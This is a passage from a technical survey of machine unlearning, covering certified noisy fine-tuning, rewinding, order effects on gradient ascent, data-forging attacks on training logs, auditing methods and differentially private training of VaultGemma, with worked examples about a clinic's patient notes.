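One published run on the 20,000-weight network took 30 steps, with a weight limit of 20, a gradient limit of 10, a learning rate of 0.01, a shrinkage setting of 50 and noise of 0.25. Accuracy fell almost to zero during these steps. Ordinary fine-tuning then overtook retraining in accuracy within about one pass over the data, which Koloskova and colleagues take as a sign that the model had kept useful information.

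The following arithmetic is again not theirs. Each step multiplies the existing weights by $1 - 0.01 \times 50 = 0.5$. After 30 steps, the direct share of the starting weights is

$$0.5^{30} \approx 0.000000001,$$

or about one billionth. The starting weights had a length of at most 20, so what remains of them has a length of about 0.00000002. Meanwhile, each step adds noise with a length of about $0.25 \times \sqrt{20{,}000} \approx 35$. Shrinkage halves the old noise as well, so the total settles at about 41.

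The original model can also influence the result indirectly, because each gradient depends on the current weights. But a clipped gradient moves the weights by at most 0.1 per step, and after shrinkage all 30 gradients together contribute at most 0.2. The formula with shrinkage prescribes a noise level of about 4.1 for $\varepsilon = 1$, which would add noise with a length of about 580 at each step. Fine-tuning therefore starts from weights that are almost entirely noise, so one could object that the method amounts to retraining.

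The run that reached 40 percent accuracy in 10 passes had no strong shrinkage, but it began by clipping the weights to a length of 0.1. Ten steps then added noise with a combined length of about 39.

### Noise in one subspace at a time

Larger networks suffer more from noise. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, by Dolgova and Stich, applies noisy fine-tuning to a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 88 percent to below 20 percent and did not recover in 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They also prove that, with this kind of proof, each step needs a minimum amount of noise however many steps the developer takes, though a different proof might allow less.

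Their alternative divides the weight space into $k$ orthogonal subspaces and runs noisy fine-tuning in one subspace at a time, keeping the others frozen. The standard deviation $\sigma$ stays the same, but each step disturbs only $d/k$ dimensions, so the length of the noise falls from $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ to $\sigma\sqrt{d/k}$. With four subspaces, it is half as long. By the end, noise has reached every direction, which is necessary because information about the forget set may be anywhere in the weights.

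Dolgova and Stich report smaller drops in accuracy and better recovery with 2, 4 and 10 subspaces. In one test that removed an entire class from CIFAR-10, their method scored 83.4 percent on test images, compared with 86.1 percent for retraining, and took 0.85 minutes instead of 46.

These results also rely on replacing weight clipping and its assumed gap of $2C_0$ with an estimate of how far apart the original and retrained models usually are. The estimate is a high value from the distances measured within 10 pairs of models. Each pair is trained with matched random choices, one model on the original data and the other with the deleted records replaced by retained ones. This allows much less noise, but the certificate holds only if the real gap is within the estimate. Ten pairs give little information about failures rarer than one in ten, whereas $\delta$ is one in 100,000. The calibration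 also takes 20 training runs, so it saves computation only if the clinic can reuse the estimate for many similar deletions. If the estimate later turns out to be too low, the clinic can recalculate $\varepsilon$ for the same model without repeating the unlearning.

### Noise scaled to the retained data

Heinzler and colleagues reduce the noise without estimating the gap from sample runs. Methods borrowed from differential privacy set the noise by global sensitivity, the largest change that $m$ records could cause in any possible dataset. Since both sides of an unlearning comparison share one retain set $R$, the noise needs to cover only changes to that set. They define the retain sensitivity of a procedure $f$ as

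$$RS(R) = \max_{|Z| \le m} \lVert f(R \cup Z) - f(R)\rVert,$$

where $Z$ ranges over all possible forget sets of up to $m$ records. The common recipe then works with $s = RS(R)$.

Suppose the clinic publishes the median length of stay, which can be anywhere from 0 to 100 days. The retained patients stayed 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 days, so their median is 5. Adding any one patient moves the median by at most half a day. In the worst-case dataset, with stays of 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100 days, adding one patient could move it by 50 days. Noise scaled to the actual retain set is therefore 100 times smaller than noise scaled to the worst case.

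Differential privacy can't use this shortcut, because its two datasets could get different amounts of noise, and the amount could reveal which one was used. For the same reason, the clinic mustn't scale the noise to the records it is deleting. The reference doesn't have those records, so it couldn't match the noise.

Heinzler and colleagues apply the idea to Newton steps by replacing the worst-case curvature with the curvature of the retained data. Their examples are problems with a known structure, such as support vector machines and principal component analysis. They leave open how to compute retain sensitivity efficiently. This would be especially hard for a neural network, where the maximum covers every forget set that someone could have added before training.

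### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

Another way to narrow the gap is to return to an earlier checkpoint, when the gap was smaller. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) trains a model for $T$ steps, saves a checkpoint $K$ steps before the end and adds noise to the final weights. To delete data, it returns to the checkpoint, takes $K$ steps on the retain set and adds noise again. Exact replay has to start before the first use of any forgotten example, but rewinding can start later because the noise covers the influence those examples had by the checkpoint.

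If no one saved a checkpoint, they can reconstruct one by reversing the gradient steps. For a smooth loss $f$ and a small enough learning rate, the previous weights are the solution of

$$\theta_{t-1} = \arg\min_x\left\{-f(x) + \frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert x - \theta_t\rVert^2\right\}.$$

For a forget set of $m$ records out of $n$, the gap in the common recipe is

$$s = \frac{2mG}{nL}\,h(K).$$

Here $G$ limits the gradient from any record and $L$ limits how quickly gradients change as the weights move. When $m$ is much smaller than $n$, the last factor is approximately

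$$h(K) \approx (1+\eta L)^T - (1+\eta L)^K.$$

If $K = T$, the factor is zero and the method is full retraining without noise. For smaller $K$, the problem is that two training paths on a non-convex loss can move apart exponentially, even after the forgotten data is gone. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Descend or Rewind?*, prove that the gap for convex losses grows only in proportion to $T-K$. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\eta L = 0.01$, the formulas give these noise levels, relative to no rewinding:

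| Share of training repeated | Non-convex loss | Convex loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 50% |
| 90% | 63% | 10% |
| 99% | 9% | 1% |

For a neural network with these values, repeating half the training would reduce the required noise by less than 1 percent. A smaller $\eta L$ or a shorter run would make rewinding more useful.

The 2024 proof assumes that every step uses the whole dataset, but real training uses random batches. The 2026 paper extends the proof to random batches by bounding the average gap, which multiplies the noise by $1/\delta$. With $\delta = 0.00001$ and the same bound $s$, the noise is 100,000 times larger.

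The experiments don't test the certificate at its full strength. In 2024, Mu and Klabjan compared methods at a fixed noise level of 0.01, used large random batches and estimated $G$ and $L$ from samples. In one experiment, they made a face classifier forget some celebrities' photographs. After they repeated a little over a third of the training, the model had an AUC of 0.95 on test images, compared with 0.98 for a retrained model. (AUC measures how well a model separates two groups, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.) An attacker who compared the models before and after deletion could identify the forgotten photographs with an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.81 when the second model came from noiseless retraining. The noise may well explain this difference, because it makes comparing the two models less informative.

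The 2026 experiments compared rewinding with continuing to train the finished model on the retain set, both without noise. On hospital records, rewinding moved the weights towards the retrained model, while further training moved them away from both the original and retrained models. On the face classifier, further training hardly changed the model, and rewinding moved it away from the original without bringing it much closer to the retrained one.

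## Can unlearning be guaranteed without knowing how the model was trained?

Most certified methods assume something about how the model was trained. Rewinding needs gradient descent with a known learning rate, and the Newton step needs a convex loss that included a random term from the start. If a contractor fine-tuned the clinic's model and left no record of how, the clinic could still run gradient ascent or NPO, which need only the model and the forget set. It could also run noisy fine-tuning, which needs the retain set as well. Recent proofs limit what both approaches can achieve when nobody knows the training history.

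### Why the order of training matters

Yu and colleagues study gradient ascent on a linear model that trains in two stages. Each stage fits its own records $X$ with targets $y$ by minimising

$$\lVert X\theta - y\rVert^2 + \mu\lVert\theta - \theta_{prev}\rVert^2,$$

where the second term keeps the weights near $\theta_{prev}$, where the previous stage left them. One model trains on dataset A and then on B, and the other on B and then on A. Both then take the same gradient ascent steps on the same $k$ forget-set records $X_U$. With learning rate $\eta$, each step has the form

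$$\theta_t = (I + M)\,\theta_{t-1} - c, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U.$$

The vector $c$ depends only on $\eta$ and the forget set, so subtracting one model's step from the other's cancels it. If $\Delta_t$ is the difference between their weights after $t$ steps, then

$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t\,\Delta_0.$$

$M$ has positive eigenvalues in the directions that the forget-set records span, so the difference grows there by a constant factor at every step. $M$ is zero in all other directions, so the difference does not change in them.

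The theorem turns this into a bound on predictions. Let $d_t$ be the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions on $m$ test records, with $m \ge k$. From some step onwards,

$$d_t \ge \frac{\sigma^2\lVert P\Delta_0\rVert^2}{4m}(1+\rho)^{2t}.$$

Here $P$ projects onto the span of the forget set, $\rho$ is a weighted average of the positive eigenvalues of $M$, and $\sigma$ measures how strongly differences in that span show up on the test records. If the data come from continuous distributions, all three factors are positive with probability 1. If two models are each within $\epsilon$ of the same retrained model in mean squared difference, they are at most $4\epsilon$ apart. Once $d_t$ exceeds $4\epsilon$, at least one of them must be more than $\epsilon$ from the retrained model.

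For example, suppose a model with two weights predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and starts at $(0, 0)$. Dataset A is the single record $x = (1, 0)$ and dataset B is the single record $x = (1, 1)$, both with target 8. With $\mu = 1$ for A and $\mu = 2$ for B, each training stage halves the model's error on the record used in that stage. Training on A and then B takes the weights to $(4, 0)$ and then $(5, 1)$. Training on B and then A takes them to $(2, 2)$ and then $(5, 2)$.

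Now B is the forget set. Both models have the same retrained model, $(4, 0)$, which predicts 4 for B's record. With a learning rate of 0.025, each gradient ascent step increases the error on B by 10 percent, which gives these predictions for B:

| Steps | A then B | B then A | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 4 |
| 7 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 4 |
| 15 | −0.4 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 50 | −227 | −109 | 4 |

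No single number of steps suits both models. An engineer who knew that the retrained model predicts 4 could stop each one at the right moment and avoid the exponential growth. The first model would have the weights $(4, 0)$ and match the retrained model exactly. The second would have $(3.5, 0.5)$ and predict 3.5 for A's record instead of 4. Its weights would differ by 3 when they need to differ by 4, and more gradient ascent can't correct this because every step changes both weights by the same amount. This fixed difference seems a more serious obstacle than the exponential growth, because no stopping rule removes it.

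### The same effect in language models

The proof covers only linear models, so Yu and colleagues tested the idea on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages, which covered instruction following, the TOFU author profiles, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal data was the forget set. They placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last and kept the other three in the same order, so all four versions of a model have the same retrained model as their target.

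After one pass of gradient ascent on the refusals, the average log-probability of "Sorry, I can not assist you" and 20 paraphrases had fallen by these amounts:

| Refusals learned | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 0.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 0.6 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.9 |

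The same procedure on the same data had up to 40 times as much effect on one version of the smallest Llama as on another. In the largest Qwen model, the refusals and their paraphrases became more likely overall when that stage had come last. Yu and colleagues call this slowness a recency effect. They tested 15 combinations of model and method, with NPO and SimNPO among the methods, and found the effect in 13. The linear example doesn't predict it, because in that example the model that learned B last moves away from B faster. If the effect carries over to the clinic, notes from the most recent round of fine-tuning would be the slowest to unlearn.

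The side effects also depended on the order. In the two largest models, the change in accuracy on the mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Testing a model beforehand wouldn't necessarily show how it would respond to unlearning. Some versions of the two smaller Llama models made nearly identical predictions on both forgotten and retained prompts at first, then diverged within a few steps of unlearning.

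In a smaller experiment on paraphrases, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned two differently worded harmful answers and one refusal for each of 40 unsafe prompts, in six different orders. Gradient ascent then targeted one of the harmful answers. In the two orders where the model had learned that answer first, both harmful answers became less likely than the refusal. In the other four, only the targeted answer did.

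Most of these results come from a single seed. Yu and colleagues repeated the unlearning with four seeds for the smallest Qwen model, and the runs agreed closely for the first few steps, then spread out. They also didn't train the retrained models that serve as targets, so the experiments show how far apart the versions end up but not how far each one is from its target.

Yu and colleagues rule out a method that uses only forget-set gradients, ignores the training history and still matches retraining every time. They say the result doesn't apply to methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for deletion during training, or certified procedures with more access to the model or data. Replaying a logged run, for example, reproduces the order of training, so the order can't cause an error.

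### What a certificate for every training procedure costs

Noisy fine-tuning is not subject to this theorem because it trains on the retain set and adds noise. Its certificate holds for any training history, since clipping brings any two starting models within a known distance of each other. The certificate would therefore cover the clinic's model, but Gunn proves that an unlearning method with a certificate this general gains almost nothing from the trained model.

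The proof uses a rigged training algorithm. Choose a marker $x_*$ that isn't in the training set $D$, such as a note about an invented patient. Take any ordinary training algorithm $A$, and let $\bot$ be a blank model, for instance one with every weight set to zero. Define

$$A_*(S) = \begin{cases} \bot & \text{if } x_* \in S \\ A(S) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the unlearning method $U$ has a certificate for every training algorithm, it has one for $A_*$. Some certifying algorithm $\bar{A}_*$, which takes only the retain set as input, must then produce output close to that of $U$. Two deletion requests can leave the same retain set $R$.

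1. The training set is $D$, without the marker. Training gives the ordinary model $A(D)$, and someone asks to delete $F$. The certificate makes $U(A(D), D, F)$ close to $\bar{A}_*(R)$.
2. The training set is $D$ plus the marker. Training gives the blank model, and someone asks to delete $F$ and the marker. The certificate makes $U(\bot, D \cup \{x_*\}, F \cup \{x_*\})$ close to the same $\bar{A}_*(R)$.

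Unlearning from the trained model and unlearning from a blank one both give distributions of models close to the same reference, so the two distributions are close to each other. For an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ certificate, they are within $(2\varepsilon, (1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta)$. Any usefulness in the resulting model must therefore come from the data that $U$ reads, mainly the retain set. Gunn describes such methods as essentially "re-training in disguise".

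A proof that makes no assumption about training has to cover $A_*$, even though nobody would train a model with it. The unlearning method has no information about which algorithm was used. The blank model can also be any other fixed model, such as the public model that the clinic's contractor started from. A fully general certificate then guarantees little more than the result of fine-tuning that public model again on the retained notes.

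### Can noisy fine-tuning still save time?

Koloskova and colleagues report that noisy fine-tuning reached 40 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 10 passes over the data, while retraining took 18 passes. Gunn's argument limits how much of that reduction can come from the original model.

Suppose noisy fine-tuning from the original model reaches the target within 10 passes in 99 percent of runs. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the same procedure started from a blank model can miss the target in at most

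$$e^{2} \times 1\% + 0.004\% \approx 7.4\%$$

of runs. Noisy fine-tuning doesn't even need the marker argument. The blank model is also within the clipping limit, so the method's own theorem applies directly to the two starting points and lowers the figure to about 2.7 percent. The bound covers the whole run, including the noiseless passes at the end, because they are post-processing.

If the runs had a certificate with $\varepsilon = 1$, a blank start would therefore be almost as fast, and the saving would have to come from the training recipe. But by the earlier calculation, the published noise gives the shortest run an $\varepsilon$ of about 6.6, and at that value the blank start could fail every time without violating the bound. The saving may well have come from the original model, but only because the guarantee was too weak to prevent it. Running the same noisy procedure from a blank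 model would show which explanation is right, but comparing the procedure with ordinary retraining can't.

The algorithm $A_*$ returns a blank model whenever it sees one particular note. An unlearning method can benefit from the trained model if its proof makes an assumption that $A_*$ violates. The proofs for the Newton step, rewinding, and noise injection with an estimated gap all make such assumptions. With these methods, though, the patient's guarantee depends on whether the contractor really trained the model as assumed.

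### Why the weights can't settle the matter

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor can't verify unlearning from the finished model alone, because training with or without the forget set can produce the same weights.

A step of gradient descent depends on its batch only through the average gradient. If a batch without the patient's note has nearly the same average gradient as one with it, the two produce nearly the same update. A dishonest clinic could therefore edit its training record, replacing each batch that contained her note with a batch that didn't. The saved weights would stay the same, but the record would describe a run that never used her note. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

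Large batches make it easier. Let the gradients of individual examples have mean $\mu$ and total variance $\sigma^2$. For a batch of $b$ random examples with average gradient $g$, Chebyshev's inequality gives

$$\Pr\big[\lVert g - \mu\rVert \ge a\big] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,a^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $a = 0.1$, at least 90 percent of batches of 1,000 examples lie within 0.1 of the mean, and at least 99 percent of batches of 10,000 do. Any two batches this close to the mean are within 0.2 of each other.

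Thudi and colleagues tried this on LeNet-5, a small image network, with MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits. To hide one image, they drew random batches without it and kept the one whose update came closest to the recorded weights. With batches of 1,000, the remaining error was about 0.000001. When they could draw only from a fixed set of 1,000 images, the error was still below 0.0001.

Forging can take as much work as honest retraining. Testing $M$ candidate batches takes $M$ gradient steps, and one pass over MNIST in batches of 1,000 takes 60, so hiding a single image that appears once per pass takes as much computation as retraining when $M$ is 60. Forging appeals to a dishonest provider because the model keeps everything it learned from the deleted data.

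From this, Thudi and colleagues conclude that approximate unlearning is not well defined, since one set of weights can count as both learned and unlearned. That conclusion holds if unlearning only means that some training run on the retain set could have produced the weights. The certified definition instead compares how probable the weights are under each procedure. A fair coin can land heads 100 times in a row, but that result is strong evidence that the coin isn't fair. The argument is much stronger as a claim about verification. An auditor with one finished model has a single draw from an unknown distribution and can't tell from it which procedure the clinic ran. Thudi and colleagues say that certified methods, too, need a check that the provider ran the certified algorithm.

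### Checking the training record

An auditor can ask for a log of the checkpoints, batches and settings, then recompute each step and check whether it produces the next checkpoint. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes a dispute over how much error to allow. Baluta and colleagues argue for none, because floating-point arithmetic is deterministic, and they prove that existing attacks can't reach zero error. On one GPU, an auditor can meet this standard by replaying the logged run exactly. With many processors, the auditor has to allow for small rounding differences, and a forger can pass off the errors in a fake log as rounding.

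Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, argue that an auditor could catch forgers even then. Under mild conditions on the loss, they prove that the volume of data points whose gradient matches a given one to within $\epsilon$ shrinks at least as fast as

$$\epsilon^{(d-r)/2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features in a record and $r$ counts the directions in which changing the record hardly changes the gradient. For linear regression $r$ is 2. With 100 features, halving $\epsilon$ then reduces the bound by a factor of $2^{49}$, or more than 500 trillion. A random record would almost never work as a forgery, so a forger would have to construct unusual ones, and statistical tests might expose them.

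This bound describes how fast the volume shrinks, but not how large it is at the tolerance an auditor would use. Thudi and colleagues got within 0.000001 by combining ordinary images into large batches. Dixit and colleagues extend their bound to batches, but the MNIST result suggests practical tolerances may be too loose for the bound to help.

Taking away the forger's freedom to choose batches may be more effective. If the provider commits to the data and the random seed before anyone asks for a deletion, it can't later select batches that suit it. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. The paper adds defences against two known forging attacks. One searches through random batches, as Thudi's group did, and the other replaces each deleted example with its nearest neighbour from the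 same class. Other attacks may still work. A log or a commitment also has to exist from the start of training, so neither helps a clinic whose contractor left no record.

### Telling an unlearned model from a retrained one

An auditor who has the resources to retrain the model can test the unlearning procedure itself. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) formulates this test as a game, borrowing from cryptography. The examiner chooses a training set, receives a model trained on it, and chooses the forget set. She then receives an unlearned model and a retrained one in random order and has to identify which is which. The method passes if no efficient examiner can do meaningfully better than guessing.

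They played this game with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using three heuristic methods and one certified method for neural networks. With randomly chosen forget sets, the examiner was right more than 60 percent of the time at every set size they tried, in 128 trials each. When the forget set was a whole class of images, she was always right. She detected the heuristic methods mostly because they scored lower on a membership attack than the retrained model did, so a method can be detected for forgetting too much as well as too little.

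The adversary won every game against the certified method at all five noise levels tested, from 0.00001 to 0.1. This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the retrained model in the game contains no added noise, unlike the reference model in many certificates. At the lower noise levels, the adversary had a better clue because the unlearned model behaved too much like the original.

The game is also stricter than the definitions of exact and certified unlearning because the examiner keeps the original model, whereas a certificate limits only the distribution of the unlearned model by itself. Brimhall and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can pass when training is random, because the examiner can run the method on the original model and see which candidate matches. The same access would defeat SISA, the sharded training method, although its unlearning is exact. After a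 deletion from one of 20 shards, 19 of the models are identical to the originals, while a fresh retraining would change all 20, so the examiner would win without learning anything about the deleted record. A win therefore shows that the two models were produced differently, but the auditor still has to find out whether the difference comes from the forget set.

### Certification without a retrained model

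Retraining for an audit defeats much of the purpose of unlearning, so Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, ask how much an auditor can establish without retraining. They taught invented facts to language models with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, then used various methods to unlearn some of the facts. They also trained a reference on the same text without the facts to be forgotten, which let them check the auditor's verdict in 45 combinations of model and seed.

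Yang and Yeung's first certificate used fixed thresholds. The unlearned model had to keep its loss on retained facts below 0.5 and return close to the original model after relearning the forgotten facts. The retrained reference, which by definition has unlearned perfectly, passed the full certificate in only 1 of the 45 cases. Even the original model, whose recall of the retained facts is as good as any model's can be, failed the loss threshold in 41 cases, so the thresholds were too strict for these models. They could set better thresholds from the reference's scores, but that requires the retrained model the auditor was trying to do without.

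A more modest test worked better. It compares new wordings of the forgotten facts with invented facts that no model ever learned. For each group, the auditor subtracts the loss of the base model, which predates all the invented facts, from the unlearned model's loss. If the difference is significantly lower for the forgotten facts, the model retains some information about them. This test rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained reference in 44.

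The test needs enough never-learned facts for comparison. With four forgotten facts and four never-learned ones, there are only 70 ways to divide the ranks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. Testing 20 models at an overall level of 5 percent requires a p-value of 0.0025 or less for each model, so the test could not have rejected any model, however much it retained. With 16 never-learned facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498 of 820 unlearned models.

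A model can also pass unlearning tests while retaining everything it was supposed to forget. Yang and Yeung took the original model and subtracted 10 from the scores of the tokens in the answers to be forgotten, much like closing the gate $g$ in the invented clinic example. In 12 of the 45 cases, this model passed every test based only on queries. Fine-tuning the model or inspecting its weights should expose the trick, but an auditor who can see only its answers can do neither.

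A deeper difficulty is that the retain set can help a retrained model predict the forgotten facts. Yang and Yeung prove that, under certain conditions, an auditor can reliably pick an adequate model without retraining only if her measurements determine how well the retrained model would predict those facts. Suppose all her measurements agree at two clinics, but at only one do the husband's retained notes reveal the patient's diabetes. She has to give the same verdict at both, although the retrained models differ, so she is wrong about at least one. TOFU has this problem because a model can partly infer the answers from their style. The retrained model had never trained on the forgotten questions, yet its loss on them was only about 0.5 to 2, compared with about 8 on the new questions used as the never-learned comparison. No unlearned model came near 8, and the test rejected all 16 candidates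 in each of three runs. An auditor who knows the training pipeline or can examine the weights might do better, since the theorem doesn't cover such access.

### Evidence that the provider makes itself

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that the provider should give the user evidence of deletion. If $q$ is the probability that the original model gives an answer $y$ and $p$ the probability under the unlearned model, the evidence is the gap per token,

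$$G = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{q}{p}.$$

Unlearning is auditable if $G$ separates forget-set answers from retained ones. Tiwary and colleagues also require the model to forget, keep its other knowledge, and not reveal through its answers what it has unlearned. None of the 11 methods they tested on TOFU met all four requirements. NPO failed only the requirement to keep other knowledge. Gradient ascent wasn't auditable, perhaps because it damages forget-set and retained answers alike.

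Their remedy first trains the unlearned model further until $G$ reaches 6 on the forget set, while holding it near zero on the retain set. The training objective therefore produces the evidence directly, and the target may be well above the gap that retraining would produce. Suppose the drug's name is a single token, to which the original model gives a probability of 98 percent and the retrained model 2 percent. The retrained model then has a gap of only 3.9, whereas a gap of 6 requires lowering the probability to 0.24 percent.

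The second stage answers users with the original model but checks each draft for leaks. It computes $G$ for the draft, and if the gap is too large, it discards the draft and tries again without the words that appeared in it. This improved the scores on all four requirements on average, and the provider can show the user a clear gap between the two models. But the original model was still trained on the patient's notes, so anyone who obtains its weights also obtains whatever it memorised about her.

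## Can provable guarantees reach large language models?

Exact methods already run on language models with billions of weights, as long as the developer prepared for deletion before training. Certificates based on noise can do without that preparation, but they have worked well only on small networks.

### Why more weights need more noise

The length of the added noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. In the 30-step run by Koloskova and colleagues, noise of 0.25 per weight had a length of about 35 on a network with 20,000 weights. On a model with 7 billion weights, the same noise would have a length of

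$$0.25\sqrt{7{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 21{,}000.$$

Clipping limits the model's weight vector to a length of 20 in both cases. If that length is spread evenly over the small network's weights, a typical weight is 0.14, and the noise is nearly twice as large. In the large model, a typical weight is only 0.00024, and the noise is about 1,000 times as large. A looser clipping limit doesn't help much, because the noise must be large enough to mask any gap the limit allows, so it grows with the limit.

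Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge this "curse of dimensionality" as a limitation of their method. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues encountered it when they applied the method to all of ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 94.7 percent to 10 percent, the level of random guessing. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 46 percent after five passes and 71 percent after fifty, while full retraining for 100 passes reached 94.3 percent. A ResNet-18 trained from ordinary random weights usually gets well past 71 percent in fifty passes, so the noisy model seems to have been a worse starting point.

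### Paying for deletion during training

Differential privacy moves the work of unlearning to the original training run. If training is differentially private, the model trained on $D$ is already within $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ of a model trained without any one record. If someone asks to delete that record, the unlearning procedure can return the model unchanged and still satisfy the certified definition with the retrained model as the reference, so the clinic wouldn't need to have kept the retain set.

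The standard training method is DP-SGD. For a batch of $B$ examples, it computes a separate gradient for each example, clips each one to length $C$, adds them up, adds noise and takes the average:

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\text{clip}_C(\nabla_\theta\ell_i) + zC\,\xi\right).$$

Here $\xi$ is a vector with one standard Gaussian entry per weight, and $z$ sets the amount of noise. Clipping limits how much any one example can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size.

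*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 1 billion weights that Google trained this way from the start. The training data was the 13-trillion-token collection used to train Gemma 2, an earlier Google model. The guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

DP-SGD copes with a billion weights because its batches are enormous. The noise in the average gradient has a length of about $zC\sqrt{d}/B$. With VaultGemma's $z = 0.614$ and its batches of about 518,000 sequences, that is

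$$\frac{0.614 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}}{518{,}000}\,C \approx 0.04\,C,$$

or 4 percent of the longest gradient that clipping allows. With a batch of 500 sequences it would be about 39 times that gradient. Noisy fine-tuning can't dilute its noise like this. It has to hide a gap between two whole models, and a larger batch doesn't make that gap any smaller.

Large batches take a lot of compute. Training VaultGemma took 100,000 updates on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. At its batch size, that is about 53 trillion tokens, four times the size of the dataset. In their blog post *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise training a much smaller model with much larger batches than one would otherwise choose. They also found that raising $\varepsilon$ helps less and less unless compute or data grows too.

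### One record or thirty

The guarantee weakens quickly when a request covers several records. Suppose someone deletes two. Removing the first can make an outcome at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, apart from $\delta$, and removing the second can multiply that by $e^{\varepsilon}$ again. For $k$ records, Koloskova and colleagues give the general rule

$$(\varepsilon, \delta) \;\rightarrow\; (k\varepsilon,\; k e^{k\varepsilon}\delta).$$

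Applied to VaultGemma, it gives:

| Sequences to delete | $\varepsilon$ | Largest factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.00000000011 |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 0.00000001 |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 0.0009 |
| 30 | 60 | $10^{26}$ | above 1 |

If the patient's 30 notes were in 30 different sequences, the rule would give her no guarantee. The row for seven sequences matters because the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Documents from most sources were included fewer than three times.

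The rule describes the worst case. If VaultGemma's guarantee behaved like that of a single addition of Gaussian noise, a test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would detect the presence of one sequence about 2 percent of the time, two sequences 5 percent, seven sequences 50 percent and thirty sequences practically always, so the patient would still have no useful protection.

To give her 30 notes a combined $\varepsilon$ of 1, the clinic would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 1/30 per note, which requires at least 30 times as much noise as protecting one note. It could instead protect each patient as a unit by clipping the combined contribution of all her notes. Sinha and McKenna recommend this whenever the data divides clearly between users. VaultGemma protects sequences because web text doesn't divide that way.

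If 1,000 patients withdraw, the $\varepsilon$ guarantee still holds for each patient when the model is compared with one trained without her alone. The bound grows to $1{,}000\varepsilon$ only when the model is compared with one trained without any of them.

### What the guarantee costs in ability

The *VaultGemma* report compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, which has 1.5 billion weights. These are the scores, in percent, for easy science questions (ARC-E), choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA):

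| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that privately trained models perform about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. Differential privacy probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2.

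The largest relative loss is in general knowledge, as expected, because a model that must behave almost as if it had never seen any given sequence can't learn much from a fact that appears in only one. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially doesn't know such a fact, but can still learn one that occurs in many sequences.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap when models wrote longer texts. The measure was FactScore, the share of a text's statements that a reference source supports. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43 percent, Gemma 3 1B 52 percent and GPT-2 28 percent. On science topics, VaultGemma and GPT-2 both averaged about 39 percent, and Gemma 3 1B averaged 50 percent.

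Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training texts and checking whether it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma reproduced none of the texts, even approximately, while all the Gemma models without differential privacy reproduced some.

VaultGemma is also a released model whose guarantee covers deletion, at least for one sequence. If someone asked Google to delete one, the bound would hold without any change to the weights. Google presents the model as protection against memorisation, though, not as a way to answer deletion requests. Its more recent work on deletion concerns auditing. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) presents a statistical test for whether two sets of observations come from different distributions. Such a test can find evidence that a deletion failed but can't prove that one succeeded.

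### Guarantees for the fine-tuning data alone

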